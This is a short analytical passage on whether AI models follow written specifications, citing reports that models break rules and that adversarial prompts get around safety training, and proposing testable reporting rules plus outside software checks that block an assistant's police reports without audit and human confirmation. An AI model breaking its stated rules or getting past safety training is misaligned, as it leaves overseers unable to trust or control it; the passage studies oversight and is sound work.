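A model that has learned a rule may still break it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new Model Spec, 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). According to He and colleagues, agents often fail to apply even simple rules consistently, and adversarial prompts can get around safety training. Beltoft and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that developers can align a model with a written document.

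This objection still applies when the arguments are better, but explicit conditions make failures easier to find. Each row of the reporting rule's table describes a kind of conversation that a developer can test. If the assistant reports a film, the developer can check whether the rule allowed that or the model broke it.

For a separate action like contacting the police, a developer can also put the check outside the model. Ordinary software could block every report unless the latest audit was satisfactory and a person had confirmed that the danger was serious. This would prevent many wrongful reports, but it couldn't make the assistant detect a real threat, and it wouldn't control what the assistant tells the people in the room.
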